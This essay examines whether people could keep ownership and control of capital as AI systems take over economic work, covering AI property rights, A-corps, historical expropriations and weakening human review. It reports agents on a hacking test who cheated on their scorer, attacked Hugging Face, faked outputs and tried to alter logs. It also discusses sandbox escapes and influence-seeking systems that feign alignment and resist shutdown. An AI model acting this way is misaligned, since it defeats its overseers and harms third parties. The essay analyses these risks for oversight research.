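If AI systems, like tractors, keep none of what they earn, M in the formula starts at zero and stays there, however fast the economy grows. Owners have a reason to want this, because an AI that keeps a tenth of its earnings costs more to use than an equally good one that keeps none.

Millidge largely accepts the point about incentives and sees little direct economic reason to build AI systems that pursue long-term aims of their own. He expects them to appear anyway, because of mistakes, hostile people, or competition that pushes companies to give their AI systems more and more autonomy. He thinks people would have to prevent populations of AI systems that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs from forming.

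One of his readers thinks people would probably keep most of the capital even without a ban, if developers can make AI systems that are reliably loyal and just as productive as disloyal ones, and if nobody resorts to violence. This reader argues that the aristocracy would have fared much better if a large share of the industrialists and workers had been devoted to making aristocrats richer. Another reader objects that people can be talked into bad deals, so an AI that is good at dealing with them could extract more from them than we would expect from today's economy.

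Growiec and colleagues describe what might follow if some AI systems did control their own earnings. Managers might hand over that control to win market share, or the systems might take it. The systems could then operate as legal persons, through parent companies, through human "puppets", or illegally. In the researchers' model, the human share of capital would shrink towards nothing even if these systems respected human property. But the model mostly assumes this result, because its human economy runs on human work with AI at most as a tool, and so stagnates while the AI economy booms. Growiec and colleagues give no reason why people who own chips and robots would not use them to run equally capable AI systems.

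Mowshowitz expects AI systems to end up with the capital if they are allowed to own property. He thinks they would find it very hard to operate and transact without that right. That seems overstated, because an AI system could spend money it doesn't own, as a purchasing manager does with her employer's money.

An AI that manages human property could still gain a good deal from it. *How to Count AIs* (2026), an article on legal liability for AI agents, discusses "A-corps", companies that AI systems would run and people would own. It acknowledges the objection that successful A-corps could leave AI systems in control of much of the economy. It also suggests that an owner might rationally pay a high-performing AI a salary by letting it use some of the company's assets for its own goals. If a salary makes the AI work better, the owner has less reason to forbid it from keeping anything. The article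 adds that owners would be less willing to pay a salary if the AI's goals differed from their own.

Even when no salary is paid, people can own assets on paper while machines run them. An AI-run company might reinvest every dollar for a century. A shareholder would lose nothing as long as she could sell her shares for their full value or insist on a dividend. If she could do neither, she would formally own her shares but have no effective control. All the capital would still appear in the statistics as human-owned, and the growth-gap formula would show no loss. A ban on AI ownership could therefore preserve the human share of capital while doing little for the owners.

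### Which assumptions matter most

Suppose people start with all the capital, capital earns 15% a year, and AI managers keep 1% of the return on people's capital as a salary, which they reinvest. If people also reinvest everything they receive, the AI managers will own half of all capital after about 530 years. If people instead spend 5% of their wealth each year, it takes about 78 years.

Whether people's spending grows with their wealth matters as much as how much they spend at first. In the earlier case, machines start with 1% of the capital, all capital earns 15% and nobody pays salaries. If people keep spending the same sum as in the first year, it soon becomes trivial relative to their wealth, and the machine share levels off at about 1.5%. Machines reach parity after 103 years only if people's spending rises in line with their wealth, and by then people would be spending 19,000 times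 as much as at the start. The cost of staying alive could ruin people with little capital, but it could not deprive humanity of its share unless it also rose enormously.

A lasting difference in returns is much harder to overcome. If machine-held capital earns 15% and human-held capital earns 10%, machines will hold as much as people in 103 years, even if people spend nothing. To prevent that, people would have to tax machine-held capital, stop AI systems from acquiring any, or get equally good returns from AI systems that really work for them.

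## Whether property law would protect human owners

All of these calculations assume that owners can get what they are legally owed. A property right consists of a record, a court that interprets it, and force to carry out the court's ruling. Suppose a woman owns 1% of a robot factory and its managers stop paying her dividend. Her proof of ownership is an entry in a share register, usually a row in a database. She shows it to a judge, who decides what it entitles her to. If the managers ignore the judge, the court can order the company's bank to pay her, or it can send bailiffs to seize the machines, and the police will help if anyone resists.

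*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes law as a way of coordinating millions of people around shared expectations. A company's managers usually pay its owners because they expect the bank to obey a court order, and the bank obeys because it expects the police to obey it too. Owners therefore rarely need bailiffs or other force to collect what they are owed, but this works only while nearly everyone involved does what the others expect.

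In an AI-dominated economy, machines could do most of this work. Software already keeps the registers. AI systems might draft the rulings and later make them, and machines might guard the factory and carry out seizures. The woman would still have her row in the database, but her dividend would depend on who could edit the database, how the AI judge interpreted the law, and whose orders the guards followed. People could decide to keep human judges and police, since enforcement is a small part of any economy. But a human bailiff could do little against machines that kept him out, and a state that no longer needed the woman's work or taxes might not send him at all.

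### Owners who lost everything

Mowshowitz quotes several AI-safety writers who doubt that human property rights would survive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, objects that people treat human property law like a law of physics. He compares claiming to own superintelligent machines to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says that ownership has not reliably survived changes this large in the past. Kulveit mocks people who admit that their labour will lose its value but are sure that their shares in AI companies will always keep theirs.

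Yudkowsky's objection applies to machines that are strong enough to ignore the law and have no reason to obey it. Habryka's objection is a claim about history, and a good deal of evidence supports it.

Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer on Portugal in the decades around 1600, when many merchants came from families that had converted from Judaism. The Inquisition knew that these merchants were often rich and some still practised Judaism in secret. It took everything its victims owned and used the money to find more victims. The king and the nobility could do little to stop it.

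The blogger Guive Assadi discusses two later cases in *The case for AI property rights*, an essay he last edited in January 2026. Between 1918 and 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalised Russian industry without compensation. In the 1830s, the United States government took the lands of the Cherokee, with whom it had signed treaties, and moved the tribe to Oklahoma. The Supreme Court held in *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832) that Georgia's laws did not apply on Cherokee territory, but neither the ruling nor the treaties protected the Cherokee, because the other side had more force.

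Assadi thinks history is less bleak than the sceptics suggest. Under British rule, some Indian royal houses kept their lands until 1948, and even the Mongols and the conquistadors left some property with the people they conquered. The worst case he knows of is Tasmania, whose people had been cut off from the mainland for about 12,000 years when Europeans arrived around 1800. They had no authorities that the settlers could negotiate with. The settlers killed many of them in a short war and moved the survivors to a penal colony, where they gradually died out. Assadi concludes that AI systems are more likely to expropriate people if a separate and far stronger society of machines appears suddenly than if AI systems join human organisations bit by bit.

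### Giving AI systems a stake

Assadi wants to let AI systems own property so that they have something to lose if property law collapses. He compares people in a machine economy to Alaskans. Alaska's wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war against them. He thinks they hold back mainly because seizing everything in Alaska would make every other owner in the country fear being next. People would stop working and investing, so the states that took Alaska's wealth would find little to buy with it.

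This makes secure property a focal point, an arrangement that each party keeps to because it expects the others to. The arrangement would not depend on AI systems liking people or needing their work. Even if people lived entirely on returns from capital, robbing them would make each AI system less sure of its own property.

Alaska is weaker evidence than it looks that property law would protect human owners, because the other states would gain little by seizing its wealth. Taking $1 trillion from Alaska would give each resident of those states only about $3,000. Alaskans also have protection beyond property law, because they elect senators and have relatives in other states.

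The historical cases support Assadi's claim that expropriation is expensive, but they give less reason to think the expense would prevent it. Russia's economy suffered so badly that within a few years Lenin gave up on abolishing property, yet the owners of the big factories did not get them back. In Portugal, foreign merchants became reluctant to trade with Portuguese merchants because they could not recover a loan once the Inquisition had jailed the borrower. Expropriation hurt the country, but the Inquisition gained from it and was independent enough to continue.

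Assadi also argues that companies would work harder to build AI systems that share their aims if those systems could demand wages, because a company would then recover the cost of training an AI system only if the system chose to hand money back. This is in tension with his main argument, since an AI system that hands over everything it earns has no property to protect. One that keeps a lot has a stake in the law but can also outgrow its human owners.

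Barnett, who forecast the fall in wages, makes a similar case for giving AI systems legal freedom. He expects the first AI agents with aims of their own to be too weak to take over the world. Because their owners could shut them down or retrain them, they would have good reason to hide those aims or try to escape. If they could own themselves and make contracts, they could pursue their aims openly. Barnett's example is an AI that aims to get as many paperclips as possible. At roughly human levels of ability, it would do better to earn money and buy paperclips than to steal them and risk deactivation. If an AI turned out to share human aims, it could give its income to people, so Barnett thinks the policy would do little harm in that case.

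One critic replied that this draws a line that seems reasonable to people but means nothing to the AI. An AI allowed to own property can get more paperclips than one that isn't, but it could perhaps get even more by also secretly starting a pandemic, since machines don't fall ill. Barnett answered that people also have conflicting aims and mostly live in peace, because crime usually doesn't benefit them. The critic thinks most people are also strongly motivated to fit in, and that AI systems might not be. If they aren't, legal rights would make honest trade more attractive to them without making undetected crime less attractive.

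### From conflict to trade

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, state this argument mathematically. They imagine two players, people and AI systems, whose aims partly conflict. The AI systems can plan, and they have some chance of winning a fight but are not certain to win. Each side can attack the other or ignore it. For people, attacking includes shutting the AI systems down, retraining them or keeping them under total control. An attack by either side aims to disable the other permanently, because a weaker attack would invite revenge.

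The first number in each cell is the AI systems' payoff and the second is the human payoff.

| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI systems ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI systems get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by keeping the peace. If people keep the peace, the AI systems get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace too. Attacking is better for the AI systems either way, and the same reasoning applies to people. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are arbitrary, and the result depends only on their order.

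Salib and Goldstein think current law helps create this situation. A company that owns a slightly disobedient AI has a strong incentive to replace it with a more obedient one, and the police would side with the company. Threatening the AI with punishment would do little to deter it, since it already expects its owner to delete it.

They also doubt that a right not to be deleted would help on its own. Suppose that when people exploited AI systems that obeyed, this right raised the AI systems' payoff from 0 to 1,500 and lowered people's payoff from 5,000 to 3,500. AI systems would then do better by obeying than by fighting, and people would still do better by exploiting them than by leaving them alone, so there would be a kind of peace. But if exploiting obedient AI systems had originally been worth only 3,999 to people, this peace would be impossible, because people would have to give up more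 than 1,000 and still have more than 3,000 left. People would also be tempted to withdraw a right that cost them money, and AI systems would know this.

A treaty in which both sides promised not to attack would also fail, because after an attack there might be no court left to hear the case. Salib and Goldstein propose small contracts instead. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. Without enforceable contracts, this would be another prisoner's dilemma, since whoever received the goods first would do best by giving nothing in return. A court that awards damages removes that incentive, and each side gains 3 from the exchange. AI systems would also need the right to own property, so that others couldn't take their earnings, and the right to sue people who deliberately damaged them, so that people couldn't threaten damage when making an offer.

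Each exchange gives both sides a payoff of 3, while a successful attack gives the attacker 5,000. But an attack ends trade, which could otherwise continue indefinitely. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the lower value a player puts on later gains, and say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges. This is true only if the discount is very small. If each exchange is worth a fraction d less than the one before, an endless series of them is worth 3/d, which exceeds 5,000 only when d is below 0.06%. That limit is equivalent to a discount of almost 20% a year if the two sides trade daily, but less than 1% a year if they trade monthly.

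Peace also requires trust. Even with contract rights, an AI that expects people to attack does better by attacking, because its payoff is 1,000 instead of nothing. If a lasting peace is worth 6,000 to the AI, it should choose trade only if it thinks people are more likely than not to do the same. If peace is worth 10,000, a one-in-six chance is enough. Contract rights therefore make peace possible but not certain, and they help more when the two sides have more to gain from each other.

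### When one side grows much stronger

The bargain depends on people having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein accept that if people have nothing to sell, the best strategy for AI systems will again be to seize what people own. They also limit their argument to AI systems of moderate power. A system that could reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them.

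People could sell land, chips and other resources, but only until AI systems had bought what they wanted. After that, peace would depend on trade in human labour. Salib and Goldstein rely here on comparative advantage, which can keep trade going without guaranteeing anyone a living wage. They add that the outcome depends on which resource the AI systems are short of. For example, if an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible is short of chips, it may hire people to look after its servers, because people don't run on chips, and pay them in energy or medicine. If it is short of energy, it would rather do the job itself and let people "starve in the dark", because each person uses energy that it could turn into more work.

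People's work could become less valuable to the machines long before that point. If each exchange were worth 0.3 instead of 3, it would take 16,667 exchanges to match the gains from an attack. A discount of 0.006% per exchange would then be enough to make trade worse than attacking, however long trade lasted.

An attacker would also give up less than the model assumes. The model treats all AI systems as one player, so after destroying humanity they have nobody left to trade with, and their winnings stay at 5,000 forever. Salib and Goldstein use a single player because copies of the first human-level AI might share the same goals. But even a single player could invest what it took and keep increasing its wealth. If there were many AI systems, they could trade with one another, and by attacking they would lose only their trade with people.

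Expecting the balance of power to shift can also cause a war. If people think AI systems will soon be stronger, they have a reason to attack while they can still win, much as fear of a rising rival may have helped to start the First World War. Salib and Goldstein think growing gains from trade would reduce this danger. They would also deny AI systems the right to improve themselves, copy themselves without oversight, or keep their abilities private. But denying AI systems the right to improve themselves would not stop AI companies from building stronger ones.

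There is evidence that trade between people makes peace more likely. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In one experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as studies finding the opposite. But the groups in these studies still had something to offer each other, and even that did not save the merchants in Portugal, who were useful to the whole country.

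### Taking only from people

Mowshowitz thinks AI systems might rob people without putting the systems' own property at risk. If people did not lose their wealth fast enough by other means, he would expect AI systems to agree to take it while still respecting each other's property. He says this has often happened to groups that were rich but otherwise powerless.

Assadi recognizes the danger and names three rules that AI systems might settle on instead of property rights for everyone: property rights only for a single superintelligence, only for those with superhuman skill at coordination, or only for AI systems.

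A single superintelligence would have no other owners to worry about. Assadi thinks one could emerge if AI systems improved their own software very quickly, which depends on how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if that number is above one and fizzles out if it is below one. He considers both about equally likely on recent evidence. But recent progress also relied on growing supplies of chips and data, which would not be available during a sudden burst of self-improvement. He therefore personally estimates the chance of such a burst at only 5–10%.

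He also doubts that AI systems would coordinate perfectly. Even rational parties fail to reach agreements when they can't prove how strong they are or can't guarantee that they will keep their word. Two AI systems might jointly build a "treaty bot", a third AI that enforces their agreement, but one of them could hide a back door in it. These problems are a good reason to doubt that all AI systems would act as a single group, but a weaker reason to think human property would be safe. AI systems would not need perfect coordination to respect one another's property while taking ours, and human societies have often done the same to outsiders.

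Assadi's main answer to the last rule is that most possible dividing lines don't lead to war, and that coalitions would more likely include both people and machines. He thinks treating AI systems as slaves would make the line between people and machines more important, and he cites slave revolts that ended in indiscriminate killing, as in Haiti in 1804. He also argues that persecution spreads. The German pastor Martin Niemöller, who had supported Hitler, turned against the regime when it began persecuting Christians of Jewish descent, including members of his own congregation. His story shows that a line can move, but the first victims had already lost their rights by then.

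The removal of the Cherokee is a harder case for Assadi. He argues that it harmed Americans because other tribes became less willing to trust their offers and the wars that followed were worse. But white Americans kept trusting one another's land deeds, because they could see that the government was taking land from Indians and not from them. AI systems could draw an equally clear line between people's property and their own if registers showed which assets people owned. That line would be harder to draw if AI systems and people held shares in the same companies and owed each other money.

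The incentive to seize human property also depends on how much AI systems would gain. Suppose AI-held capital grows at 15% a year. If people own half of all capital, taking it would double AI systems' holdings, which growth alone would do in about five years. If people own 1%, AI systems would gain as much from less than four weeks of growth. Human property might therefore be safest once people had lost most of it, unless AI systems wanted something specific that people still owned, such as land.

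### Companies that machines run and people own

Mowshowitz thinks AI systems would struggle to do business without property rights, but would end up with the capital if they had them.

One possible solution is the A-corp, which Salib, Goldstein and the law professor Yonathan Arbel propose in *How to Count AIs*. Each A-corp would be a registered company that could own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. It would need an identifiable human owner, who would give a secure digital certificate to an AI manager. The manager could pass limited permissions to other AI systems, for example to sign contracts for the company. Without the certificate, an action would not legally count as the company's.

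The main purpose of an A-corp is to make clear who is responsible when something goes wrong. An AI agent can copy itself, hire other agents and delete them all when the job is done. If one of them breaks into a neighbour's network, the victim may not know whom to sue. An A-corp would have a human owner whom the victim could identify and assets that a court could seize. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib think an A-corp's AI managers would have good reason to watch their subordinates, because a careless manager could lose the money and computing power it needs for its own goals.

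Arbel, Goldstein and Salib don't expect enough companies to join a certificate scheme voluntarily, since criminals and some of their customers prefer to stay anonymous. They would require AI agents to show a certificate for any economically significant action and require businesses to check it, much as banks must check their customers' identities. A milder version could cover only areas such as finance, health care and critical infrastructure. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms, because he thinks they would mostly be useful for crime. The three scholars reply that AI systems with bad aims would seek resources anyway, and that authorities can more easily monitor and confiscate what these systems hold openly.

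They also answer the objection that successful A-corps would hasten gradual disempowerment. Without A-corps, they say, most of the profits from automation might go to the few companies that develop AI. Governments could tax A-corps and share out the money. Voters could keep AI out of critical sectors, let an A-corp grow only if it had a good record, or require developers to train AI systems in different ways so that the systems didn't all share the same goals.

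Comparing A-corps with the likely alternatives is fair, but this reply assumes that voters would still control the government and that the government could still control the companies. Gradual disempowerment is partly a theory of how people could lose both kinds of control. With registration, the government would know what each company owned and who owned the company, but this would help only if the government wanted to act.

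A-corps also weaken the case for peace through trade. In Salib and Goldstein's game, AI systems keep the peace because they have earnings to lose. In an A-corp, the human owner could take all the assets as dividends and close the company. An AI manager would have earnings to lose only if the owner chose to pay it. People would keep more of the capital, but they would depend more on AI systems being loyal or controllable.

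### What the law says now

Under American law, AI systems have neither rights nor duties. They are property, and an owner may copy, change or delete them. An AI system can't make an enforceable contract of its own, and whatever it earns belongs to its owner. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the EU consider a status of "electronic persons" for some robots, mainly to settle who pays for damage, but the EU has not created one.

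Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI, including Idaho in 2022 and North Dakota in 2023. Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, animals, plants or bodies of water. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also stop AI systems from owning property. Laws like these hinder what Assadi and Barnett want, and would prevent AI systems from openly building up their own capital.

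Laws that deny AI systems legal personhood do much less about companies that people own and AI systems run, because a company is already a legal person. Wyoming and Tennessee even recognise "decentralised autonomous organisations", whose members can leave decisions to an algorithm. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires a corporation's directors to be human, but a human director can take an AI system's advice on almost every decision.

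## Whether owners could direct the machines they own

Suppose a woman owns every share in a freight company whose work is done by 30,000 AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents set prices, hire lorries, buy fuel and bargain with other companies' agents. Her ownership is undisputed, but to direct the company she still has to find out what the agents are doing, decide whether she wants them to do it, and give orders that they obey.

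An owner could lose control because her agents are misaligned and evade any order that conflicts with their aims. She could also lose it while they obey perfectly, if competition pushes her to stop checking on them. If she looked closely one day and told the agents to change course, misaligned agents would carry on or only pretend to comply. Obedient agents would change course at once, but she would not give the order if she had stopped checking. Better alignment would fix disobedience but not neglect, which it might even encourage, because people check reliable machines less often.

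### Machines with other aims

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI-safety researcher Paul Christiano described how disobedient systems might arise. Developers create a modern AI system by searching through a huge number of possible systems and keeping those that score well in training, rather than by writing out its behaviour rule by rule. Some of these systems might seek influence, and they would also score well, because performing well is a good way to gain influence. A high score therefore can't show whether a system shares its developers' aims or behaves well only while doing so helps it gain influence.

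Christiano didn't know how often AI systems would come to seek influence. It might be common, because many different goals give a system a reason to seek influence and few goals match the one its developers intended. But developers improve systems gradually, so a system might acquire roughly the right aims before it was sophisticated enough to gain anything by faking them. On balance, he found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

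Testing could make the problem worse. If owners give more responsibility to systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best way to gain influence. Influence-seeking agents in the freight company might earn good profits for years, then stop cooperating once people could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. Christiano imagined an automated company that runs off with the money, and military leaders whose orders are ignored.

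In the comments, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that Christiano's wording hid how such a story ends, with AI systems controlling armed force. Christiano agreed that control of the military was a central example of what he meant by influence. If AI systems had that control, no court could help the freight company's owner.

### The agents that left their test

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI acted far outside their instructions while taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI-safety organisation, investigated with two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that one agent concluded it could not solve its task legitimately and set up an unsanctioned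 message board. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used the board to help each other cheat, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

The investigators studied about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. The agents most often joined the attack to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Some tried to make their cheating look legitimate or to alter the logs. More than 7% of the transcripts contained output that an agent had deliberately faked, though all the fakes the investigators saw were easy to spot. The agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, and the investigators found no case of an agent changing the master copy of a transcript.

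This is only weak evidence for the influence-seeking that Christiano feared, because most of these agents seem to have been trying to get a better score. But that aim was enough to make hundreds of them attack a company that their instructions gave them no reason to interact with. Separate sandboxes also didn't stop them from cooperating. The surviving records are more reassuring, since they let people reconstruct what the agents did and why.

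The investigation was narrow. According to the copy of the report on the website beSpacific (2026), the three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Their agreement with the company did not cover how well its safeguards worked or how far the breach went. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and that the breach of its own systems continued after 13 July. A hacking test also gives agents more reason to break into systems than freight work would.

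The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic had described agents escaping sandboxes to cheat on tasks. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and, ideally, to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones. Owners can't use the number of incidents alone to estimate how often to expect trouble, because it leaves out the tasks that agents completed as instructed.

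### Why owners might stop looking

Kulveit and colleagues describe four pressures on companies to hand over decisions to AI systems, even when those systems are obedient. The first is competition. AI systems should eventually make better and faster decisions about investments, suppliers and the use of resources, so strict human oversight would put a company at a disadvantage.

The cost of checking shows how strong this pressure could be. Suppose an agent costs $2 an hour and makes 10 decisions an hour, while a human reviewer costs $60 an hour and can check 20. Each decision then costs 20 cents and each check costs $3. A company that checks every decision pays $3.20 per decision, 16 times as much as a rival that checks none.

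Checking is profitable only if it prevents more than $3 of losses per decision on average. If it catches one mistake in every 1,000 decisions, the average mistake must cost the company more than $3,000. If agents improve until checking catches only one mistake in every 100,000 decisions, the average mistake must cost more than $300,000. Companies would probably go on checking very large decisions, such as whether to buy a ship. They would have little financial reason to catch mistakes that hurt only other people.

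Companies can copy AI systems far faster than they can train people, which adds to the pressure. Investors would favour businesses that can expand without waiting to train more people, so closely supervised companies could become a smaller part of the economy even if none of them relaxed its rules.

Regulation also adds costs to employing people, such as minimum wages, safety standards and payroll taxes, but Kulveit and colleagues see few equivalent costs for AI. A law requiring human review would help careful companies, because their rivals would have to pay for it too. But Kulveit and colleagues expect regulators to fall behind, partly because AI systems are complex and hard to inspect.

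Finally, people and companies invest less in skills they expect machines to take over. That makes automation more attractive, which gives people even less reason to learn those skills. People can lose some skills without losing control. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS. But an owner who can't judge an AI system's work can't tell when to take back a decision. She could hire experts only if enough people had kept training for work that machines already did.

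### What a thousand reviewers can see

Even an owner who ignored these pressures might not be able to keep up with her AI agents. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI labour may be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee closely. The freight company's 30,000 agents each make 10 decisions an hour, or 300,000 in total. If the owner employs 1,000 reviewers who each check 20 decisions an hour, they check 20,000, or just under 7%. She would need 15,000 reviewers to check everything. If the number of agents doubled every year and the number of reviewers stayed the same, the reviewers would check about 0.2% of decisions after five years.

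Reviewing 7% of decisions can catch common faults. If 1% of decisions are bad and reviewers pick cases at random, they will find about 200 bad ones an hour, which is plenty to show that something is wrong. Auditors use samples in the same way.

Random checks are much worse at catching a rare disaster. Reviewers would miss a single ruinous decision 93% of the time. If a harmful plan consisted of ten separate decisions, they would have about an even chance of seeing at least one, but that one might look harmless without the other nine. They could do better by concentrating on the riskiest decisions, but another AI system would have to sort through all 300,000 to find them.

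### When code outgrew its reviewers

Software companies provide some of the best evidence on what happens to human review when machines produce more. Programmers submit each proposed change to a program as a "pull request", and a colleague traditionally reads it before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year.

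| | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share that drew a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. These figures imply that the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, so people reviewed more than before but a smaller share of the total.

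The study found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes did not seem to need extra bug fixes soon afterwards. But He and colleagues caution that these measures miss undiscovered defects, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain. The company also gave its developers unlimited access to AI tools, so its output probably rose more than it would at most companies.

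This supports neglect as an explanation better than disobedience. Nothing in the study suggests the AI systems resisted anyone, and managers could presumably have insisted on more human review. But they had set a target for completed pull requests, and that number went up whether or not a person had read the code.

Other evidence suggests the same, though less clearly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed between 54,000 and 162,000 completed pull requests per quarter. People typically reviewed a smaller share of the changes that showed traces of AI than of those that didn't, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared once the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so it may be due more to who was using AI than to how reviewers treated AI code. Human comments per line of code fell for every type of change, including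 those without traces of AI.

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers at a large multinational said that AI-assisted coding had increased the burden of review, which can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped checks. Survey respondents in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) also reported more pressure from the volume of changes. One company, StrongDM, has removed people from the process and instructs its agents that humans must not review code.

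AI developers face the same problem. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's AI model, Claude, writes more than 80% of the code that goes into the company's products, and that its engineers ship about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the real gain in productivity is unclear. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck there. It calls this an example of Amdahl's law, by which speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time.

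Suppose a project takes 80 hours of writing and 20 hours of review. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, the project takes 28 hours, and review accounts for 71% of them. Speeding up the writing further can save at most eight more hours, while dropping review would save 20. As AI speeds up the writing, a manager in a hurry has more reason to cut review, the only step in which a person looks at the work.

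Software may not be typical. Programmers can run a program to test it and can often undo a bad change, so they may need human review less than people who sign contracts or move goods. Other businesses would therefore take a bigger risk than software companies by dropping human review.

### Steering by results

An owner might give up checking decisions and judge her agents by their results. Shareholders already do this. Most know little about what their companies do from day to day, yet companies serve them well enough that people are happy to buy shares. If AI systems kept honest accounts, the owner of the freight company could read the profit figures and replace any agents that performed badly.

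Christiano's essay describes how owners could fail to direct their machines. Trial and error works very well for goals that people can measure quickly, such as persuading a voter. It works badly for goals such as helping the voter decide whom to support, because nobody can easily score the result. He also says it is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to increase one's wealth on paper than one's effective control over resources. He thinks machine learning will widen this gap by letting people try a vast number of strategies.

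Suppose the freight company's owner tells her agents to raise customer satisfaction, which she measures with a survey. The agents find that scores go up if they make the survey hard to reach for anyone with a complaint. She notices and forbids it, so they find another method, which she also forbids. Christiano expects corrections like these to work for a while. Eventually the methods become too complicated for people to follow, so the owner needs AI to find the loopholes, and she has to judge that AI by some measure as well.

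His example of investors is the most relevant to ownership. They own shares in increasingly profitable companies and sometimes try to use the money to change the world. They have no real effect, because the advisers around them manipulate them into thinking they do. For example, an owner might pay to clean up a river and receive reports that the work had succeeded when the river was still dirty.

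Misalignment and neglect are hard to tell apart here. Christiano treats the problem as a failure of alignment, since the systems don't do what people intended. But it can arise without any system having a secret plan, and competition causes much of it by rewarding whoever scores best.

One could reply that companies and governments have always chased targets and societies have coped. Christiano accepts that the early stages would look much like corporate lobbying and other familiar failures. Shulman raised a different objection, that this halfway state would not last. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the manipulation. If they had already lost the power to do that, they would eventually lose nearly all control over the future.

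Christiano's essay describes how failure might happen, but he said in the comments that his median expectation was that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

### Advice that people like

There is some evidence on whether people notice when AI advice misleads them. Sharma and colleagues, several of whom work for Anthropic, used AI to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment.

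About one conversation in 1,300 had the potential to severely distort the user's picture of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. Conversations with the potential to severely distort value judgements or actions were rarer. The researchers found signs that the user had actually adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. They think the true rates are probably higher, since people who regret following advice may never come back to say so.

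Moderate or severe potential for harm appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use. Among conversations that users chose to rate, the share of moderate or severe cases seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the mix of people giving ratings may have changed.

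Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more positively than average, which is the study's most relevant finding for owners. It fits Christiano's scenario about investors, because an adviser trained on its clients' approval could learn to mislead them in ways they enjoy. But the study covered individuals in single conversations, many of them asking about their private lives, and an owner with accounts, auditors and money at stake may be harder to fool. The low rate for software doesn't show that people control the code, since the study measured whether users stayed true to their own beliefs and values, not whether they checked the work.

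### Letting machines check machines

The most promising reply is that aligned AI systems could oversee the decisions. The freight company could have AI overseers read all 300,000 decisions an hour and pass the most worrying 5% to people. The 1,000 reviewers could handle those 15,000 decisions with time to spare. If an AI check cost about as much as an AI decision, full checking would double the cost per decision instead of multiplying it by 16, so companies would face much less competitive pressure to skip it. The software company that He and colleagues studied has already moved much of its checking to AI.

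Christiano argued that this would probably work for some time, because most ways of tampering with the information people rely on would go through intermediate stages, where a weaker AI could recognise hints of trouble. Even if alignment failed, he thought people would most likely first manage to build AI systems that helped defend them against other AI systems. He expected this defence to break down eventually, but quite late.

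The reply assumes that the overseers are themselves aligned. Christiano compares them to an immune system and says they work only while they can outthink the systems they oversee. If AI systems become more sophisticated than people, the overseers must also be AI systems, and their training could make them influence-seekers too.

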